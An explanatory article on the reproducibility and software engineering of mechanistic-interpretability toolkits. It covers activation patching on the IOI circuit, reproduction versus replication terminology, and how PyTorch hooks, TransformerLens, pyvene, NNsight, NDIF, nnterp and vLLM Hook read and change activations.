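# Reproducibility and software engineering of toolkits for analysing neural network internals

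## What these toolkits do and what it means to reproduce a finding

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers study the network's internal values as well as its inputs and outputs. Most of them work on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and use software libraries to record these values, change some of them and compare the output before and after. Small differences in how this software works, or in how researchers use it, can change the numbers they report.

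### One pass through a transformer

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by today's standards, but researchers still use it because it runs on an ordinary laptop and many papers already describe its internals.

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model looks up a vector for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer adds its output to.

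GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention layer moves information between positions through 12 parallel heads. In each head, one pair of matrices (query and key) determines which earlier positions the head reads from, and another pair (value and output) determines what it writes at the current position. If $x_i$ is the residual stream entering attention layer $i$, and $h_{i,j}$ is the layer's head $j$, the layer's output is $y_i = \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i)$ and the stream becomes $x_i + y_i$. The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The computation from tokens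 to logits is called a forward pass.

Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in their review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, that a researcher can examine what a single head or MLP contributed to the prediction because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it. Much of the method described below depends on this.

### Recording and changing activations

An activation is any vector or tensor that the network computes between input and output. The least intrusive experiment only records activations. A researcher can then train a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict a property such as a noun's grammatical number from the recorded activations. Sawant and Krejčí compare probes to thermometers in the hidden layers, but note that a probe can detect information without showing whether or how the model uses it.

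Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. One way to address this is to train a separate model, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that the features are easier to interpret than the neurons. The SAE has its own weights, so a finding about its features depends on both the SAE and the original network.

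Researchers intervene on a network to learn what it uses. One intervention, ablation, removes a component's information by replacing its activation with zero, random noise, an average, or the value from another input. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's average output as a constant. They instead used the mean activation over a reference set of sentences. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of sentences determines what the ablation removes.

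Activation patching takes the replacement value from a second input. Neel Nanda, who wrote the open-source library TransformerLens, works through a case in TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*. The clean prompt opens with "After John and Mary went to the store" and ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the next word should be "John". The corrupted prompt changes the second "Mary" to "John", so that the right answer becomes "Mary". Nanda measures the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary" and gets 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one. He then runs the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and one position he overwrites the residual stream with its value from the clean run, and he computes

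$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

where each term is a logit difference. A result near 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a result near 1 means that it restored the clean behaviour. Nanda repeats this for every layer and position. In the early layers only the position of the changed name has an effect, and then heads in layers 7 and 8 move the information to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

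### The indirect object identification circuit

Nanda's prompts are examples of indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang and colleagues introduced. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives a typical sentence, "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. The paper describes the IOI circuit, which will serve as the running example, as the most studied language model circuit in the literature.

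Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects that each take up a single token. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a logit 3.56 higher than the subject's on average, and the indirect object's logit was the higher of the two in 99.3% of examples. The team then looked for the circuit, the subset of components and connections that produces this behaviour. They started at the logits and worked backwards, patching individual paths between heads to see which heads influenced which.

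The final circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes. Three of these classes explain most of the behaviour. Duplicate token heads detect that a name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass that signal on and steer later heads away from the repeated name. Name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside it except the MLPs and embeddings. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit matches the full model after this ablation. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's fell short by 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87%. Miller and colleagues showed that this percentage is sensitive to details of the ablation. Faithfulness also doesn't show whether the circuit includes all the backup heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference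 fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their job. They therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. Random removals suggested that they did, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly as much as the full model's original logit difference.

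Suppose a second team wants to repeat this analysis. It would need:

- the exact weights, since in a first look at GPT-2 medium Wang and colleagues already found influential heads that did not attend to the two names in the same way;
- the tokenizer, because the templates assume names of one token, and a name that splits in two shifts every later position;
- the prompts, meaning the 15 templates, the lists of names and the order in which the names appear;
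- the hook points, which are the named places in the model where the team read or replaced activations, together with the token positions involved;
- the ablation, in this case a mean over sentences with three unrelated names, taken separately for each template;
- the metric, including the order of averaging (Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and took the percentage afterwards); and
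- the versions of the software, because an update can change what a layer returns without raising an error.

A prose description rarely conveys all of this reliably. In the TransformerLens notebook, for example, the text explains how to ablate head 7 in layer 0, but the code beneath it sets the head index to 8, so the loss it prints (up from 3.999 to 5.453) is for head 8. Anyone who followed the text alone would ablate a different head and might not understand why their loss didn't match.

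The choice of metric can also make results hard to compare. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an analysis of when GPT-2 small fails at IOI, reports an accuracy of 79.7%, far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported in 2022. The two figures may not conflict, because the studies used different sets of sentences, and Wang and colleagues counted how often the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject, which is easier than making it the most likely word in the whole vocabulary. Checking one figure against the other requires knowing the scoring rule and prompts behind each.

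### Reproduction, replication and generalisation

Reproduction means obtaining the reported result again from the original code and data. Replication means obtaining a consistent result with new code or newly sampled data on the same model. Generalisation means finding that a result holds in another model, task or input distribution.

For the IOI circuit, a team that downloads Wang and colleagues' code and gets 87% again has reproduced the result. A team that rewrites the experiment in a different library, or draws fresh names for the same templates, has attempted a replication. A team that looks for the circuit in GPT-2 medium, or changes the kind of sentence, is testing whether it generalises. Wang and colleagues changed the sentences by adding another, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then ranked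 the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. This limits how far anyone can extend the explanation, but it does not count against the 87%, which concerned other inputs.

These definitions stay close to those in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). That report defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and replicability as consistent results across studies of the same question that each obtained their own data. It defines generalizability as the extent to which results apply in other contexts or populations. The only difference is that replication, as defined above, also covers new code run on old data. In interpretability that is often the more demanding test, because a template can produce a thousand new sentences in seconds, while rewriting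 the analysis can expose a mistake in the original.

Other communities have used the same words the other way round. Plesser's *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (2018) traces the confusion to the early 1990s, when the geophysicist Jon Claerbout used "reproducing" for running the same software on the same data. Analytical chemists and metrologists had long used "reproducibility" for agreement between different laboratories. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, first followed the metrologists' usage. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two definitions, so badges issued before the change use the terms in the opposite way from those issued since.

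| Usage | Another team runs the original code | Another team works independently |
|---|---|---|
| Claerbout | reproducibility | replicability |
| ACM, before the 2020 change | replicability | reproducibility |
| ACM, since the 2020 change | reproducibility | replicability |
| National Academies | reproducibility | replicability (with new data) |
| Goodman and colleagues, as Plesser describes them | methods reproducibility | results reproducibility |

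Interpretability researchers have not settled on one usage either. *Mechanist* (2026), which compares AI systems that run interpretability experiments, uses 16 recent papers as "reproduction targets", but each system receives only the claim and may not see the paper or its code, which makes this replication under the definitions above. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which sets out a way to evaluate interpretability research by running it, treats "replication quality" as one part of reproducibility and considers generalisation separately. Readers of any such study are safest ignoring the label and checking which materials the second team had.

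The National Academies committee expected a second team with the complete code and data to reproduce a result, in many cases down to the last digit. Several systematic efforts to reproduce results across the sciences failed more than half the time, mainly because the original researchers had left out details of their data, code or workflow. A failed replication is harder to interpret than a failed reproduction, because careful work can fail to replicate when the thing under study varies in ways nobody had measured. A successful reproduction doesn't show that the result is correct, since rerunning code that contains an error will reproduce the error.

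### From private hook code to shared libraries

Early interpretability researchers wrote their own code for each project. Most of these models run in PyTorch, which lets a user attach a function called a hook to a chosen module. The hook runs when the forward pass reaches that module and can read or replace its activation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the usual practice as using hooks in a notebook, which works until the model is too large for a single machine. At the AI company Anthropic, they built Garçon, an internal tool of about 1,000 lines that ran the model on a server and gave fixed names to the places where researchers could intervene. They came to use it for nearly all their interpretability work, including on models small enough for a notebook, partly because the interface was always the same.

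Garçon depended on Anthropic's own infrastructure, and outsiders had nothing like it. Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving the company because he was frustrated with the open-source tools, and he took its central idea of named hook points from Garçon. Wang and colleagues released the IOI code in a repository called Easy-Transformer, TransformerLens's earlier name. Other public libraries followed. In *nnterp* (2025), Dumas traces the field from manual hooks to pyvene, in which users describe interventions declaratively, and NNsight, which wraps existing models instead of rewriting them. Dumas's own library, also called nnterp, adds common names on top of NNsight. Anthropic has since made its own circuit-tracing method public through an open-source library, announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

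A shared library can remove accidental differences between studies. Two teams that use the same hook point in the same version of a library are at least reading the same tensor, which is not guaranteed if each team writes its own hook code. The library's maintainers can also test for faults that individual researchers would miss. Dumas reports that a 2025 update to Hugging Face's transformers package, the standard source of model code, made the layers of two model families return a single tensor instead of a tuple. The change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, and nnterp's automatic checks caught it on the first day. Dumas calls these sanity checks and says that they may miss subtle bugs.

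A library can't fix a weak inference. Training a probe correctly, for example, doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe found. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a naive version that lacked the backup heads, among others. The naive version was about as faithful, although simple knockouts more easily revealed that it was incomplete. Two teams using the same software could therefore get exactly the same faithfulness score for the naive circuit and still have the wrong list of heads.

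## How libraries read and change activations

Interpretability libraries differ mainly in how they run the user's code in the middle of a forward pass. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *NNsight and NDIF* that can be used to compare the libraries. They run the prompts "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of" in a single batch through Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. At layer 5, they replace the residual stream at the end of "Louvre" with the one at the end of "Colosseum". The model then completes the Louvre prompt with "Rome" instead of "Paris".

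### PyTorch forward hooks

A PyTorch model is a tree of modules: a layer contains an attention module, which contains several matrices, and so on. PyTorch runs a forward hook each time its module finishes, and passes it the module, its inputs and its output. If the hook returns something, that replaces the output. If it returns nothing, it can still change the result by editing the output tensor in place:

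```python
def patch(module, inputs, output):
    output[0][1, dst, :] = output[0][0, src, :]

handle = model.model.layers[5].register_forward_hook(patch)
logits = model(**batch).logits
handle.remove()
```

Row 0 of the batch is the Colosseum prompt, row 1 is the Louvre prompt, and `src` and `dst` are the two token positions. A forward pre-hook works the same way but runs before the module and receives its inputs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use one to set three layer-16 MLP neurons to a value of 10 after the prompt "The truth is the", which flips the meaning of the model's answer.

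Token positions are easy to get wrong. In the published code for the Louvre patch, `src` is 5 and `dst` is 6, and the caption describes both as the last token of the subject. But the code pads the shorter prompt on the left, and the two prompts are identical after the subject, so the last subject token must have the same index in both. At least one of the numbers is therefore the index of a different token, and following the caption would produce a different experiment from running the code.

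PyTorch doesn't remove hooks on its own. If the code crashes before calling `handle.remove()`, the hook stays on the model and alters every later pass, including any that the user meant as a clean baseline. Running a notebook cell twice can leave two copies of a hook attached. The second copy makes no difference to this patch, but a hook that adds a vector to the residual stream would add it twice.

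The code also assumes that the layer returns a tuple with the activations as its first item. If the layer returns a plain tensor, `output[0]` is the first prompt in the batch, and the patch above would raise an error because it uses three indices on a two-dimensional tensor. But `output[0][:] = 0`, which someone might write to ablate the layer for the whole batch, would run without an error and ablate it for the first prompt only. A hook that stores `output[0]` without copying it stores a reference to the same memory, so a later in-place edit to that tensor also silently changes the saved "clean" activation.

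Hooks on the same module run in the order the user registered them. In *How do I set the order of pytorch hooks?*, a PyTorch forum user describes ablation hooks that changed the model's output but seemed not to affect what a second set of hooks recorded. Setting `prepend=True`, which moves a hook to the front of the queue, fixed the order, but the recorded attention weights still didn't show the ablation. One likely reason is that a forward hook runs after its module has finished, so editing an attention module's output can't change the attention weights the module has already computed.

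A hook also can't reach values that never enter or leave a module. The attention pattern, which holds the weight each position gives to every earlier one, is often such a value. Many models compute attention with a fused kernel, a single GPU routine that computes the output from queries, keys and values without storing the full pattern. To see the pattern, the user must either load the model with a slower, step-by-step version of attention or save the queries and keys and recompute the pattern from them.

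Text generation adds a further complication because models normally cache the keys and values of tokens they have already processed. The first pass covers the whole prompt, and each later pass covers only the newest token. In later passes, `dst` would point beyond the end of a one-token tensor and raise an error. A hook that edits position −1 would silently edit the last token of the prompt and then every generated token except the final one, which the model never processes. A hook that saves activations to a single variable would keep only those from the last pass.

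### Named hook points in TransformerLens

TransformerLens names its hook points, so users don't have to find the right module themselves. `run_with_cache` takes a prompt, runs one forward pass and returns the logits and a dictionary of activations. `run_with_hooks` takes a prompt and a list of pairs, each with a hook point's name and a function. It attaches the functions, runs one forward pass and then detaches them, so users don't have to remember to remove them.

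```python
def patch(resid, hook):
    resid[1, dst, :] = resid[0, src, :]
    return resid

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    prompts, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_resid_post", patch)])
```

The function receives the tensor itself, so the user doesn't have to unpack a tuple. But if the function builds a new tensor and the user forgets to return it, the model uses the original, and the result looks exactly like that of an intervention that had no effect.

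By default, `run_with_cache` keeps every activation, so memory is a practical limit. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the attention patterns for one prompt of 2,048 tokens take up about 8.6 GB at 16 bits per number. The `names_filter` argument restricts the cache to the activations the user asks for.

Both functions work as before in TransformerLens 3, which wraps Hugging Face's own model code instead of reimplementing each model, but many hook names have changed. The hook for the query vectors in layer 5, for example, was `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` and is now `blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out`. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the old names still work as aliases and existing code needs no changes, but *The Hook System*, also from TransformerLens, lists the old attention names under a compatibility mode that the user has to switch on. It is safest to record the exact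 hook name along with the class and mode used to load the model.

### Declarative configurations in pyvene

In pyvene, the user writes a description of the intervention, and the library attaches the hooks. pyvene's *NDIF Integration* contains an example that reads an activation from GPT-2. Shortened and rearranged, it looks like this:

```python
config = {
    "intervention": pv.CollectIntervention(),
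    "component": "transformer.h[10].attn.attn_dropout.input",
}
pv_gpt2 = pv.build_intervenable_model(config, model=gpt2)
```

The call returns a wrapped model, which the user runs on prompts the same way as the original model. `CollectIntervention` only records activations, so for the Louvre patch the user would need an intervention that overwrites one activation with another.

A configuration like this is easy to save and compare, and a second team can see what the first one measured without reading through its hook code. But it works only if the model has the named module and runs it. This configuration collects the input to a dropout module in layer 10, where GPT-2's step-by-step attention code passes the attention pattern. Llama has no module of that name. When GPT-2 uses a fused kernel, it skips the module, so pyvene has nothing to collect.

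### Tracing in NNsight

NNsight users write the intervention inside a `with` block, as if the activations already existed:

```python
layer = model.model.layers[5]
with model.trace(prompts):
    layer.output[0][1, dst, :] = layer.output[0][0, src, :]
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe how this worked in 2024. Inside the block, `layer.output` was a placeholder with no numbers in it. NNsight overrode Python's basic operations so that each operation on the placeholder added a step to a graph. When the block ended, NNsight attached hooks to the modules involved, ran the model, carried out each part of the graph when its module finished, and removed the hooks. It discarded each value after the last step that used it, so the user has to mark results to keep with `.save()`.

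The current release, 0.8.4 from November 2026, no longer works this way. According to a guide in the NNsight repository, the library leaves the block before the user's code runs, extracts that code, compiles it and runs it in a separate thread. When the code accesses `.output`, it waits for the model to reach that module and then, according to the package description, gets the real tensor during the forward pass.

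This means code must read activations in the order the model computes them. nnterp's *NNsight Best Practices* warns that code which reads layer 2 and then layer 1 will fail, because the model has already passed layer 1. In the 2024 design, the order of two unrelated reads shouldn't have mattered, since each ran when its own module did. A loop over generated tokens also needs a fixed number of steps, such as `tracer.iter[:5]`, because otherwise NNsight doesn't run the code after the loop.

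A GPT-2 layer now returns a plain tensor while its attention module returns a tuple, so the `[0]` in the example is right only for some modules. Printing the model or the module's source shows which type a module returns. The gradient syntax has also changed. In the paper's examples, the gradient is requested before `backward()` is called, while current examples open `backward()` as a block and read the gradient inside it. Code copied from the paper may therefore need changes before it runs.

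### The intervention graph

The graph in the 2024 design was meant to make an experiment an object separate from the code and hardware that run the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published the idea at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference.

They start from the model's computation graph, $C = (V, A, E)$. $V$ is a set of values, $A$ is a set of operations (in practice, PyTorch modules), and each edge in $E$ connects a value to an operation or an operation to a value. The user's edit is a smaller graph of the same kind, $C' = (V', A', E')$. Two sets of edges join the two graphs:

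- getters, $\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A'$, bring values from the model into the user's operations;
- setters, $\mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$, send the results back into the model.

The intervention graph is the union of all the user's edits, $\mathcal{I} = \bigcup_i C'_i$. For the Louvre patch, a getter reads the output of layer 5, the user's operations copy one vector over another, and a setter passes the edited tensor to layer 6.

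The combined graph must not contain a loop. If an edit has a getter $(v_i, a'_j)$ and a setter $(v'_k, a_l)$, no path may run from $a_l$ to $v_i$, or from $v'_k$ to $a'_j$. For example, a user can't read layer 20 and write the result into layer 5 in the same pass, because layer 20 depends on layer 5. That experiment takes two passes, which NNsight lets the user group into a session so that the second can use values from the first.

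NNsight could save this graph as a JSON file and send it to another computer, and users could keep the file under version control. NNsight covered all 217 of PyTorch's basic tensor operations. Users could also test an experiment on "fake" tensors, which have a shape and data type but no contents, before using any GPU time.

The current release of NNsight still separates the experiment from the machine it runs on, since the same block runs on a laptop or, with `remote=True`, on a server. But NNsight now presents a trace as ordinary Python that runs alongside the model, so anyone archiving an experiment should keep the script and the exact NNsight version rather than rely on the JSON format in the paper.

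### Running experiments on a shared server

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free service that runs NNsight experiments on large open-weight models. Northeastern University developed it with the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose Delta cluster provides the GPUs. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, a request goes through five steps:

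1. NNsight creates an empty copy of the model on the user's computer, with module names and tensor shapes but no weights.
2. The user writes a trace with `remote=True`, and NNsight sends the prompts and the intervention graph to NDIF.
3. NDIF queues the request for a copy of the model that is already in memory. If the model is split across several GPUs, each receives the whole graph but holds only its own share of the weights.
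4. When the user's code needs a tensor that is spread over several GPUs, NDIF assembles it, applies the operation and splits it up again.
5. NDIF stores the values that the user marked with `.save()`, and the user's computer downloads them.

Because the server also runs the user's calculations, it can work out a logit difference and send back one number instead of large activations.

On NDIF, all users of a model share one loaded copy. They can't edit its weights directly, so one person's experiment doesn't alter the next person's. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that an intervention graph simulates a change without permanently altering the model's own computation. Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool, ran arbitrary code from its users and so needed a separate copy of the model for each of them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it unsafe for several users to share a model when they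 can run arbitrary code. This comparison would need rechecking now that NNsight compiles and runs the user's Python.

At the time of the paper, NDIF handled requests one at a time. In a test with 1 to 100 simulated users, who each asked for a random layer's output from Llama 3.1 8B, the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users and became less predictable. Running several users' requests in a single pass was planned but not yet implemented.

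According to *The Fabric*, NDIF restricts the publicly funded hardware to researchers and educators with a US affiliation or collaborator. They can use only the models NDIF hosts, which include several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, according to NDIF's *Get Started*. Some models also require the developer's permission through Hugging Face. Closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude are not available. The server's code is open source, so a group outside these limits can run its own copy if it has the hardware.

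### How large the studied models are, and how fast the tools run

To see whether researchers needed such a service, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on the internals of open-weight transformers. They chose the papers from the 411 references in a 2024 survey of interpretability, excluding any that were published before 2019, had no experiments, or used only closed, custom or non-transformer models. For each paper they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%. The median open model released in 2019–2020 was 2.7 times the size of the median model studied, and by 2024 this ratio had grown to 10.3.

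The cause of this clear gap is less certain. The team suggests that engineering and infrastructure may contribute. Researchers also choose small models on purpose because they are easier to analyse, as Wang and colleagues did for the IOI circuit. The sample comes from the references of a single survey, and the team estimated missing MMLU scores from models of similar size.

The paper also compares NNsight with TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit, a small library of tracing tools by David Bau. Each library loaded a model on a machine with four H100 GPUs and then ran activation patching on a batch of 32 IOI examples. The times are in seconds:

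| Library | GPT-2 XL: loading | GPT-2 XL: patching | Llama 3.1 8B: loading | Llama 3.1 8B: patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.15 | 0.073 | 4.53 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.14 | 0.074 | 5.74 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 8.99 | 0.205 | 20.63 | 0.332 |
| NNsight | 3.53 | 0.073 | 5.99 | 0.335 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that speed is no reason to prefer one library for local work, except that TransformerLens takes about three times as long to load a model. They attribute this to how it converts weights into a standard format. In their results, TransformerLens also took nearly three times as long to patch GPT-2 XL, but they don't mention this exception. Both TransformerLens and NNsight have changed their internals since, so these numbers may not describe the current versions.

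The team tested remote execution on OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Loading the largest one on their own machine took 23.7 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds of setup on NDIF, where it was already in memory. They report that NDIF saves time for models of 3 billion parameters or more. In their figures, this is true only if loading time is included, in which case NDIF is already faster at 1.3 billion. Patching alone was slower on NDIF at every size, taking 2.74 seconds for the largest model compared with 1.89 locally. At those rates, a researcher who has the hardware and keeps the model loaded would save time by working locally after about 27 batches. Most researchers don't have the hardware for a model that large, so being able to run it at all matters more to them than the difference in speed.

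The team also compared NDIF with Petals, in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers. The two were about equally fast at plain inference, but NDIF was much faster at patching because Petals has to send the activations to the user's computer for editing and then back.

### Reading activations inside fast inference engines

Companies that serve models to many users run them on inference engines, which are much faster than ordinary PyTorch code. vLLM is a widely used open-source example. In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote that such engines allowed no access to a model's internals. NNsight now includes a wrapper for vLLM, and other groups have built their own tools.

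Ordinary hooks don't work well with these engines. vLLM records GPU operations as a CUDA graph and replays it for each token without going back to Python, so it never calls a Python hook. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM add-on that avoids this problem. By default, it makes the step that records or edits activations part of the CUDA graph and sets aside memory for each layer's results. Users can still attach ordinary hooks, but the engine must then run more slowly, without CUDA graphs.

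The user lists what to capture or change in a configuration file. One example file is for detecting prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a model's input to take control of it. It specifies IBM's Granite 3.1 8B, 41 attention heads, and the query vector of the last token only. The add-on saves queries and keys, and a separate program recomputes the attention pattern from them. The recomputed values may differ slightly from those the engine computed.

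Ko and colleagues say that the default method slows generation only a little, but the main text of their report has no timings. They advise capturing as few activations as possible, because saving too many can cancel out the engine's speed. The tool is therefore better suited to monitoring a few known heads than to searching a whole model for a circuit. A configuration could help a second team if it comes with the version numbers, since version 1 depends on a newer part of vLLM and replaced the class that users load models with.

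*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) deals with models split across several GPUs. Its method records activations while the model generates text normally, without extra forward passes or interference with the key-value cache. It can also steer the model by adding a vector inside chosen layers. The paper reports that this works at normal inference speed on models of up to 70 billion parameters.

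### What a shared server means for reproduction

If two teams run the same script on NDIF in the same week, they almost certainly use the same weights, numerical precision and model code. This avoids many of the accidental differences that can arise when each team sets up the model itself. NDIF also lets groups without large GPUs check claims about large models, which most of the field could not otherwise do.

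However, neither team controls the server. If its operators update a library or change how a model is split across GPUs, the same script may return slightly different numbers, and the users may not know why. NDIF's status page lists the models it currently hosts, but it may no longer host a paper's model by the time someone reads the paper. If the weights are still public, readers can load them elsewhere, but they would need to know the exact model revision and the software the server was running.

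Agreement between two runs on the same server is also limited evidence that the results are correct. If NDIF assembled a split tensor incorrectly, both runs would give the same wrong answer. A team can guard against this by running a few prompts on a separately hosted copy of the model and comparing the activations. It should also save the key activations from the original run, along with the date and version numbers, so that others can compare their results with them if the server changes.

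The table below summarises the main tools. The last column gives the release, or the date of the source where the version number is less certain.

| Tool | How it gives access | Models it covers | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | functions attached to modules | any PyTorch model | part of PyTorch |
| TransformerLens | named hook points | over 9,000 language models in more than 50 architecture families | version 3 |
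| pyvene | configurations that the library turns into hooks | PyTorch models, including those loaded through NNsight | documentation from October 2024 |
| NNsight | code in a tracing block, run locally or on NDIF | any PyTorch model, with wrappers for Hugging Face, diffusers and vLLM | 0.8.4, November 2026 |
| nnterp | NNsight tracing with common layer names | transformer language models | paper from 2025 |
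| vLLM Hook | configuration file, with capture inside CUDA graphs | models running on vLLM | version 1, November 2026 |

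## One interface for many architectures

The PyTorch hook code for the Louvre patch runs on Llama but crashes on GPT-2. Hugging Face's code keeps the list of layers at `model.model.layers` in Llama and at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2, so anyone running an experiment on both has to find the right module in each. Code can also fail silently, which is harder to notice than a crash, when one model's layers return a tuple and another's return a plain tensor.

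A common interface gives corresponding parts of different models the same name and format. Developers have built such interfaces either by rewriting every model in a standard form or by keeping Hugging Face's code and adding new names on top.

### Rewriting the model: HookedTransformer

TransformerLens 1 and 2 loaded models through a class called HookedTransformer, the library's own implementation of a transformer. To load GPT-2 or Llama, it built the network from its own parts, choosing the right variant of each, and copied in the published weights. Because the developers wrote the forward pass themselves, they could put hook points wherever they liked, including inside the attention calculation. The query vectors of layer 5 were at `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` in every model, always with the dimensions batch, position, head and head size, so analysis code written for one model could run on another.

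A single interface required someone to reproduce each architecture exactly, and architectures differ in small ways. For example, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX both encode a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors, but they do it "subtly differently", according to TransformerLens' *transformer lens.components*. The commit notes for adding the OLMo family, in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, list corrections to the dimensions of the 7B model, the type of normalisation in OLMoE, and the place where OLMo 2 applies its normalisation. Wrong dimensions usually raise an error when the weights load, but misplaced normalisation may not, in which case the user studies a slightly different network from the one the developer released.

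This work also limited how many models people could study. Bryce Meyer, who then maintained TransformerLens, used the funding site Manifund to seek money for a new design. In a later update there, he wrote that version 2 supported 200 models.

### Renaming the original: nnterp

NNsight avoids these errors by running Hugging Face's own code, but its users have to deal with Hugging Face's inconsistent names. Dumas's nnterp adds the `StandardizedTransformer` class, which loads a model through NNsight and uses a dictionary to rename its modules. For GPT-2, `transformer` becomes `model`, `h` becomes `layers`, `attn` becomes `self_attn` and `ln_f` becomes `ln_final`. Llama needs fewer changes because, as nnterp's *Basic Usage* explains, the standard names follow Llama's convention. The original names keep working, so existing NNsight code still runs.

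Renaming doesn't solve the problem of tuples and tensors. For that, nnterp has accessors such as `layers_output[i]`, `attentions_input[i]` and `mlps_output[i]`, which always read or write the activation tensor, whatever the module returns. With them, the Louvre patch looks like this:

```python
model = StandardizedTransformer("gpt2")
with model.trace(prompts):
    resid = model.layers_output[5]
    resid[1, dst, :] = resid[0, src, :]
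    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

To run it on Llama, the user changes the model's name in the first line. The code will run, but layer 5 and the two token positions may no longer be the right ones.

If nnterp doesn't recognise a model's names, the user can supply them in a `RenameConfig`. Attention probabilities take more work, because nnterp reads them from a variable inside Hugging Face's step-by-step attention code. Dumas warns that a new Hugging Face release can break this access just by renaming the variable.

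The nnterp paper gives inconsistent counts of the architectures the library covers. The abstract gives 16 families and a later section 21, while the appendix lists 26 model classes that Dumas tested, four of which still lack working attention probabilities. The appendix list is the most useful for checking a particular model, but the library has changed since. The paper leaves remote execution to future work, whereas the class in nnterp's *Documentation* now has a `remote` option and another for multimodal models. The surest way to check that a model works is to load it in the installed version.

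The paper also leaves standardised access to queries, keys, values and the activations inside the MLP to future work. Researchers who need them in nnterp have to use each architecture's own module names.

### Wrapping with adapters: TransformerBridge

TransformerLens 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, also switched to wrapping. Its new class, TransformerBridge, loads the Hugging Face model and adds hook points around its parts. Jonah Larson, who became the main maintainer in February 2026, wrote in the release announcement that the project switched because adding models had been the biggest difficulty in versions 1 and 2, and support lagged behind the field. Any difference between the library's version of a model and Hugging Face's could also cause bugs.

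The bridge needs one architecture adapter for each architecture. According to TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification*, an adapter defines three things: settings such as the type of normalisation, a mapping from the library's names to Hugging Face's modules, and rules for reshaping the weights. In GPT-2, a single module called `c_attn` produces the queries, keys and values together, so the adapter splits its output to let users hook each one. Llama has a separate module for each. The table shows how some of the names correspond:

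| Part | GPT-2 | Llama | nnterp | TransformerBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | `transformer.wte` | `model.embed_tokens` | `embed_tokens` | `embed` |
| Layer *i* | `transformer.h[i]` | `model.layers[i]` | `layers[i]` | `blocks[i]` |
| Attention in a layer | `attn` | `self_attn` | `self_attn` | `attn` |
| Final normalisation | `transformer.ln_f` | `model.norm` | `ln_final` | `ln_final` |
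| Unembedding | `lm_head` | `lm_head` | `lm_head` | `unembed` |

At release, TransformerBridge supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen families when version 2.0 came out. Models that share an architecture use the same adapter, so all 9,000 should load, but nobody has tested them all. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* lists each model's status and a text quality score that applies only to English.

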